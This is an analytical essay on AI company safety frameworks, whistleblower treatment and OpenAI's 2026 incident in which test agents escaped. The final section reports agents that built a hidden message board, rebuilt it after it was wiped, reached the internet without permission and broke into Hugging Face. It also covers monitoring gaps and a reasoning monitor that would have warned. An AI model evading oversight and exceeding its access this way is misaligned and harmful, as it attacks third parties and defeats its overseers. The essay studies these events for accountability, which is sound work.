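Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may respond to a rival's release by adjusting only the safeguards that follow from a model's rating, not how it measures the model's danger. For biological and chemical weapons, the framework compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a model can still count as High after every competitor has one equally capable.

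### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, described it as exploratory, and planned to put it into practice by early 2025. The company named Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add more precise tests.

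The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels for each danger and began to address AI that deceives its developers. The company presented the safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This gave it at least as much freedom as OpenAI's clause did two months later, with fewer stated conditions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

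The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework already included a note that the company might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Within about six months, all three companies had written into their frameworks some way to respond to a less careful competitor. The companies had different founders and histories, so shared incentives seem the better explanation. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. Competition alone would not easily lead two rivals to opposite decisions about much the same danger.

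### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Most framework commitments depend on words such as "sufficiently", so companies can dispute whether they have broken them. OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023. It announced a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far.

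Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, less than a year after announcing it, and moved some of its members to other groups. The company had never published a schedule, so it could have argued that it had until July 2027 to deliver.

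The promise should have become easier to keep over time because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and its total then tripled each year, the promised 20 units would have been under 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two. But chips were scarce in the first year, and product teams could not use any that went to safety research. No outsider could check the allocation, and OpenAI had not appointed anyone independent to report on it. The public learned of the shortfall only because people spoke to a journalist.

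### Who kept the Seoul commitments?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, including 10 of the original 16. Mistral, IBM and Samsung were among the signatories missing from METR's list.

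Compliance looks worse if one counts what the documents contain:

| Element | Published frameworks (of 12) | Share of all 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | 60% |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |

METR counted an element as present whether its wording was strict or loose, and made its count before Anthropic's rewrite. Of the five companies this history mainly follows, only xAI had no conditions for halting development. It had published a draft just before the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google had published a framework, but in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by publishing too little about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro when it released the model.

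### How one framework became twelve

Anthropic counts the spread of these policies among its successes. OpenAI adopted its own within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the idea, and Anthropic thanked it for substantial advice. The British government had also been encouraging companies to adopt such policies since 2023, and nine of the twelve frameworks appeared only after the Seoul summit. Anthropic probably influenced the form of the policies, while governments did more to get companies to adopt them.

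The similarities METR found are mostly in structure. Nearly all the frameworks cover the security of model weights, and the most common dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The frameworks vary much more in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the industry had already shown that much stricter frameworks were possible.

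Companies were least likely to adopt the most demanding parts of the frameworks. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so a company with a vague framework could still be careful in practice. They also warned that standards can fall across the industry when companies measure their own risk against competitors' risk. Companies' habit of copying a leader's framework could make this worse, because they can copy its exceptions as well as its promises.

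### Learning or erosion?

On the charitable reading, the companies revised their frameworks because they learned from using them. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test for dangers that did not yet exist, and keeping an unworkable test would only make a company look safer. Anthropic found that its thresholds were ambiguous when it tried to apply them. Some of its later changes also increased scrutiny. Its trust can now demand outside reviews, and METR used its access to disagree publicly with the company about a threshold. The published goals that replaced some firm commitments have had some effect too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early, though it had chosen the goal itself and expected to meet it.

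The less charitable reading is that companies keep the promises that are easy to keep and rewrite the others. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It has added duties to report, explain and submit to review, and removed or weakened duties to stop. On 10 February 2026, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later, it published a version of its safety policy without the unilateral pause commitment.

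The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. People discover that a threshold is badly designed mainly when a model comes near it, so developers acting in good faith would also revise a rule just before it begins to constrain them. Anthropic also issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, about one every five weeks, so almost any event in that period fell close to a revision.

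The direction of the changes is more informative. A company that is learning should sometimes find that a costly rule was too lax and tighten it, and it should replace a flawed test with something about as demanding. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without a list of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a list. Dated drafts and board minutes would show more. It would be evidence of learning if staff proposed a change after a test failed and before anyone had estimated what the old rule would cost, and evidence of erosion if the proposal followed a forecast of lost sales or a rival's launch.

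Anthropic's current policy also allows a direct test of whether its 2026 revision was sincere. The company says it gave up the unconditional pause because of careless rivals, and it has promised to delay if it gains a clear lead or if its competitors adopt strong safeguards. Either change would remove its stated reason for proceeding. Delaying at that point until it could show that it had contained the risk would be good evidence of sincerity. If it instead redefined what counts as a lead, or kept judging its rivals' safeguards too weak, the case that its commitments had eroded would be much stronger.

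## What happens to employees who raise safety concerns?

A written commitment restrains a company only if somebody inside notices a breach and tells a person who can act on it. Directors, auditors and state officials rely on these warnings, and employees give them only if they expect to be listened to and don't fear for their jobs. How a company treats employees who object is therefore good evidence about its culture, though outsiders mostly hear about the cases that ended badly.

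### Psychological safety

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. The units whose nurses thought most highly of their managers and colleagues had recorded more errors, the opposite of what she expected. An observer who did not know the error rates then visited the units and found that nurses in some of them discussed mistakes openly, while nurses in others feared blame. Edmondson concluded in 1996 that the better units had recorded more errors probably because their nurses reported more of the ones they made.

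Amy Edmondson developed the idea of psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She defined it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, asking, for example, whether colleagues held mistakes against people. Managers and others who received the teams' work rated its quality. Members of psychologically safer teams were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did so performed better. But all the teams worked for one company, and performing well may also have made some of them feel safe.

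Small changes in each person's willingness to speak can greatly affect whether anyone reports a problem. Suppose ten engineers know that a safety test was faulty, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 40 per cent.

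### Speaking up or leaving

Albert Hirschman called the two responses open to a dissatisfied member of an organization "voice" (speaking up) and "exit" (leaving). Voice tends to work better when managers believe the person might otherwise leave. Loyalty keeps people arguing for longer than they would if they cared only about their own position.

Hirschman noticed that exit gives little relief when an organisation's output affects everybody. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe is just as exposed to it after resigning. She therefore has a reason to stay as long as she thinks she can reduce the danger. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in their jobs far too long, as it did with American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official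 doubters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and prohibited them from revealing that the agreement existed. Vox reported on 17 May that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's unapproved test in India, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

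Altman said the next day that he had not known about the clause, was embarrassed by it, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Somebody drafted the clause, and other staff used it to pressure people who were leaving, so the practice did not depend on one person's mistake, though Altman may well have signed the documents without reading them closely.

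Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had restricted criticism, and he released the people who had signed them. Since October 2024, the company's scaling policy has committed it not to use such terms in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These clauses are common in American severance agreements, so both companies may have copied ordinary practice, although threatening equity that people had already earned was much less common.

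Jan Leike, who had co-led the team to which OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power, resigned in the same week as the Vox report. The Next Web quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. By his own account, then, he raised his concerns internally before resigning. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

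### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that, without effective government oversight, staff are "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024). Ordinary whistleblower law protected people who reported illegal conduct, but much of what worried the signatories was legal.

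They asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat described as protection for whistleblowers and critics:

- A company would not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- It would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would allow open criticism, as long as people protected trade secrets.
- It would not punish employees who shared confidential information about risks publicly after other channels had failed.

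The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. A mistaken employee could give valuable secrets to a rival or publish details that help an attacker. The signatories answered that people should go public only while no adequate channel existed, which gave companies a reason to build one.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Yet all four of its current employees who signed the letter withheld their names, evidently because they did not feel safe criticising the company openly. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited the staff's warnings in a letter to Altman that summer. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how to report a problem and forbids retaliation, in October 2024, only after the scandal over its exit agreements.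 By July 2025 it was still the only one of the five companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Channels and cases at the other companies

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its scaling policy. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and include instructions for reporting misconduct. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Outsiders can't tell from these policies how many people have used the channels, or whether a report has ever changed a launch.

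Some staff have tried collective pressure. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its workforce, signed a letter urging the company to drop military contracts. Several of them told TIME in August that they had received no meaningful response. Other cases concern what people may say in public. An arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her 2025 memoir because her severance agreement forbade criticism. Benjamin De Kraker, an xAI engineer, said he resigned that year after the company told him he would lose his job unless he deleted a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 model against rivals. Colleagues who saw these disputes could have inferred what would happen if they criticised a model's safety, although neither dispute was about dangerous AI.

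The public record also includes several dismissals in which the company and the employee disagree about the reason. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) covers Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal.

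| Employee | Company's account | Employee's account |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | She resigned | Google dismissed her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | She moved confidential files out of the company | She had spoken up about Gebru's dismissal |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | He leaked information | He had shared a safety document for outside comment, a normal practice, and had earlier warned the board about security |
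| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | She discriminated against a male colleague | The allegation is false; she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT |

Google and OpenAI have very different histories, so one company's culture cannot explain all of these disputes. An employer that wanted to silence a critic would look for a rule violation to cite, but critics can also break rules.

### The dismissals of October 2026

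OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

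The three replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered several accusations:

- **The press leak.** On 1 September The Information had reported fears that OpenAI's new Astra model would be harder to monitor. The researchers said they were not the source, and that the article had damaged their own work on limits that several companies would share.
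- **Contact with METR.** Korbak said he had followed the policies as they stood, in an investigation without precedent for which the company was still writing the rules.
- **Contact with other companies.** Balesni said he had negotiated over monitoring with the knowledge of directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **An executive's email.** Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

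Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety above its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI rejected this, saying that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader also strongly endorsed the researchers' recommendations to keep outside evaluators inside the company, preserve the ability to monitor models, and protect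 open discussion with other safety researchers.

By 9 October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment. OpenAI may have good reasons to stay silent, such as employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but outsiders cannot check its account without these details. Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, complained that OpenAI had policed its safety staff strictly while hardly policing its own behaviour.

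Both sides could be partly right. If the rules were changing during the investigation, the researchers and their managers may have sincerely disagreed about whether the researchers had permission. People whose job is to talk to outside evaluators also have more chances than most engineers to break rules on information, so strict enforcement would fall heavily on safety staff even if nobody wanted to silence them. It would help to know whether OpenAI wrote the relevant rules before the conduct occurred, and whether it dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches. The Safety and Security Committee could check both without publishing any secrets.

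The effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right, because most of them can't see the evidence either. Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career. An employee who has to guess might reasonably wait for a lawyer's approval before answering an evaluator's questions. California's whistleblower law would not help much, because it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

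### Three resignations in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training models, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

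According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake. If he is right that the two workforces view the danger differently but behave alike, his account supports the common-incentives explanation. However, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned OpenAI shares.

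Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Two senior employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Dario Amodei replied that he accepted far more of Coxon's argument than he rejected, but under his plan Anthropic would keep building AI (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

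At many companies, a manager who said this about the product would lose his job. Hubinger's freedom to say it suggests that Anthropic's staff have considerable psychological safety, at least when they agree with the founders about the danger. But people can be free to speak without having influence, as Hirschman's official doubters were. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) points out that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, and Anthropic had grown enormously in the meantime. A harder test would be whether an employee can safely argue that Anthropic should stop, and whether anyone changes a plan as a result.

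Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. He also doubted that politicians would act while only the companies could see what was happening at the frontier, so he decided to join METR. He wanted companies to report near misses and submit their safety frameworks to independent assessment.

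Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety staff for METR at about the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that he and Benton planned to investigate cases in which AI systems depart from people's instructions, and that both called for more openness about such incidents. Leaving gave them a different way to speak out, because an evaluator can publish findings that an employee would have to keep confidential, though only if companies continue to give evaluators access.

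### Who is left to object

A single departure can affect whether many other people speak up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person acts once enough others have. For example, ten engineers might have doubts about a launch. The first will object whatever the others do, the second will object once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up objecting. But if the second engineer has resigned, only the first objects, because each of the others is waiting for at least two people.

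Real groups are never arranged so neatly, but the example shows why a count of departures can understate their effect. Conversely, one person who speaks up can lead others to do the same, as Coxon's post seems to have done at Anthropic.

OpenAI lost many experienced employees who had raised objections in 2024. In August of that year, Kokotajlo estimated that its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about the risks. The co-founder John Schulman left for Anthropic the same month, and Lilian Weng, a safety leader, left in November, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI also dissolved three safety-related teams between May 2024 and February 2026. Closing a team can do more lasting damage than a resignation,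 because anyone who later takes over its work inherits no budget and no regular place in launch meetings.

But OpenAI also hired new people, including Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, Balesni, who had helped found the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang, who had led a team at the British government's AI security institute. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for tools to slow the automation of AI research, which showed that the company still had people willing to object after the departures of 2024. Whether the dismissals of October 2026 did more harm than those departures depends on what the 394 signatories concluded from the dismissals.

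### The people outsiders never hear from

People who resign in protest are a biased sample of a company's staff. They are probably more worried than their colleagues, and journalists rarely interview people who leave for ordinary reasons. An aggrieved employee may also exaggerate or know only one team. Even ten public resignations would be only 0.2% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees.

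Public resignations can also understate employees' safety concerns. People with unvested shares have a reason to stay, and those who leave may keep quiet to protect friendships or future jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could also keep former employees' criticism from becoming public. A company that hires people for their concern about AI will probably lose more employees over safety than one that doesn't. Newton notes that a sense of doom attracts people to Anthropic and occasionally drives them away. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that an Anthropic safety researcher left in February 2026 to study poetry, during a week in which researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI resigned publicly.

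Comparing companies by their number of protest resignations would be misleading, because few complaints may mean either that a company has few problems or that its employees are afraid to mention them. Edmondson almost made the same mistake with hospital errors. Former employees' accounts are more useful when they can be checked, as when Microsoft confirmed Kokotajlo's account of the Indian test, or when people with opposite interests agree, as Coxon and Hubinger did.

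### Giving staff a vote

One proposal is to put employees on company boards, where management could not easily ignore or dismiss them. German law already gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) studies a 1991 Finnish law that gave staff at firms with at least 150 employees the right to be represented on boards or advisory councils. The law slightly raised productivity and firms' chances of survival. Hirschman's theory would predict that fewer people would quit, but the law did not have this effect, perhaps because the representatives had little power.

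A board director elected by an AI company's staff might not favour caution. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave after Altman's dismissal in 2023 would probably have elected a director who supported him. Even if only safety staff could vote for a reserved seat, the company could change who votes by reorganising its teams, which OpenAI has done several times.

A narrower remedy would address the fear of dismissal more directly. A company could require its independent directors to review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who tests models or works with outside evaluators, and to give that person written reasons. Managers could still remove someone who leaked secrets, but they would have to convince directors who do not report to the chief executive. Colleagues would know that someone outside management had seen the evidence.

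## What did the 2026 escaped-agent incidents show about company culture?

In July 2026, AI agents (models that take actions on computers to finish a task) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Some OpenAI staff had noticed odd behaviour about six weeks earlier, but the company kept testing. Its decisions in those weeks are useful evidence about its culture because no law governed the security of an internal test and the public did not know about the problem, so staff acted on the company's own rules and habits.

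### Who saw the signs

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the company's longer technical report, which Sabin summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
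| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | The security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume |
| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert went off | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

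The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage eight days later. Those leaders fixed what looked like a faulty service, which happened to wipe the board, and the agents had built another by 8 July. At least two groups at OpenAI therefore had information that did not reach the people who decided whether to resume, even though the company already had a written plan for responding to AI safety incidents.

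The decision of 27 June looks worse now than it would have at the time. The test asked models to break into software, so staff would have expected some alarms about hacking. Suppose one such alarm in 50 came before a real escape, and each investigation stopped testing for a day. Investigating every alarm would then delay testing by 50 days for each escape caught. Staff would accept that delay if they thought an escape could reach other companies, but not if they expected only an afternoon of repairs. OpenAI has not published what the on-call staff were thinking.

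The company conceded in its post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report it released the same day used the milder "could have".

### The warnings to executives

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republishes a New York Times article.

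凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and kept improving its practices but recognised that it had to move faster.

The emails suggest that the lack of monitoring was not simply an unspoken assumption in Schein's sense, because two people had questioned it and executives had answered them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, mainly training runs and models already in use inside the company. OpenAI had ranked those risks wrongly. Many engineers may still have been unaware of the lack of monitoring. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*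 (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that tests ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default.

Monitoring would have left less computing power for tests. OpenAI estimates that its new system needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A team with a fixed amount of computing power could then run about 17 per cent fewer tests (100/120 as many), which matters when a launch date is close.

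Monitoring the model's written reasoning would probably have given OpenAI warning of the breach. The company had tools that checked such reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it later calculated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. That estimate is for the version of the tools in use in late August, after OpenAI had studied this attack, so an earlier version might have done worse.

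The New York Times did not publish the emails in full, and outsiders do not know whether the two employees had this kind of test in mind. A large company receives many warnings, and journalists look for the ones that came true. But the executives' reported answer is informative whether or not the employees were right, because it was about the schedule rather than the risk.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

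OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July (METR 2026). The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs.

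Those limits excluded most of the evidence about company culture. The reviewers studied the agents' behaviour during the attack, not the decisions staff made in May, on 27 June or on 5 July. Redwood Research added that the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims. Almost everything outsiders know about who noticed what therefore comes from OpenAI or from unnamed employees.

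Jackson and Ford (2026) describe further limits in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI did not let the reviewers look further back than 26 June, and it gave them much of the data late. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the agents. They had more than a thousand long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Jackson and Ford accept that there may have been good reasons for the limits, such as the size of the task, but they object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and the evidence. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) also raised reports that OpenAI had restricted the audit, in a September letter to Altman.

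OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone, but it chose to while its own inquiry was still going on. Redwood thanked OpenAI's staff for sharing unredacted transcripts and answering questions at a busy time. They included Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission questioned the engineers who had opposed the launch, which is how the public learned that they had argued against it the night before. The staff who were on call on 27 June have not been questioned in public.

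OpenAI also had wide discretion over which incidents to disclose. It announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, though Booth notes that no law required it to. But earlier in the year, a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki in much the same way. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI may have been open about the larger incident partly because Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police.

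### Was open access a research habit?

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before the end of 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). The employees objected that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a messaging service, and GitHub, a code-sharing site.

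A non-profit laboratory that publishes its research has little reason to hide one team's work from another. OpenAI had more reason to do so once it began selling access to its models, but broad internal access lasted for years afterwards, which is consistent with a habit from its time as a research laboratory.

But a single code store still lets engineers reuse and repair one another's work quickly. Potvin and Levenberg described in 2016 how Google, whose products were commercial rather than academic, kept most of its code in one store that most of its engineers could read. Not everyone at OpenAI shared code this way, since Dario Amodei's team had made much of its code private before leaving. Speed may explain the practice as well as history does. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, gave that reason for the whole industry, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

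OpenAI disputes part of the description. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain all its code or its model weights. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

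Broad access has become riskier even where the access itself hasn't changed. The size and disorder of the shared code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can search it quickly. In response to the July attack, OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services from its research environment and cut back permanent access rights.

Outside researchers met a similar reluctance to slow down for security. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, replied in a shared channel that it was sad the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to 凤凰网. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September another group's report of a serious flaw made no progress until one of its members contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. Personal contacts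 seem to have worked better than the official channel.

### How far the Challenger comparison goes

| | Challenger | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the design | Hot gas reached O-rings that it should never have touched | Agents reached the internet and one another, though staff had tried to prevent both |
| First response | Engineers analysed the damage and recommended flying again | Staff let one test run, then repaired a service and resumed testing |
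| Time pressure | Launch schedule | Release schedule, by the two employees' account |
| Who knew | Engineers and managers who reviewed the flights | Separate teams, each with part of the picture |
| Time from first sign to accident | Just over four years | About six weeks |
| Objections | Engineers advised against launching the night before | Two employees criticised the monitoring months before |
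| Harm | Seven deaths | Stolen credentials and data |

The two cases match well in the first three rows. In both, something happened that the design was meant to prevent, and staff dealt with the immediate fault without asking why the design had failed.

The comparison with NASA is weakest on the question of who knew about the danger. At NASA, people who knew about the erosion formally reviewed and accepted it, and Vaughan's theory depends on that shared record. The leaders who resumed testing in July 2026 could not have grown used to a message board they did not know about. The sociologist Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) describes a closer match, accidents in which warning signs had built up for years while no one person put them together. Teams with scattered knowledge need to talk to each other, whereas a company that has come to accept a danger needs someone to challenge its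 standard.

Six weeks is also a short time to form a habit, but there is some evidence that this one began earlier. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that models had broken out before and "we always try to patch them". If staff had come to see escapes as routine bugs, they had normalised a departure from the standard, and the on-call decision of 27 June would be an example. One anonymous remark cannot establish this without supporting internal incident records.

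Repairs also gave less assurance at OpenAI than they would have at NASA. Unlike an O-ring, the agents could respond to a repair by looking for another route, and they found one within days. Stopping their earlier behaviour was therefore poor evidence about what they would do next.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned around the start of October after three and a half years at the company. He attributed the failures to its general method. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that "trial and error (which it calls 'iterative deployment')" by its nature "guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as systems become more capable. If he is right, OpenAI had learned from releasing products that it could fix problems as they appeared, and it applied that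 lesson to tests where the first serious problem could harm other people.

### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. That month Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one person who spoke to Reuters.

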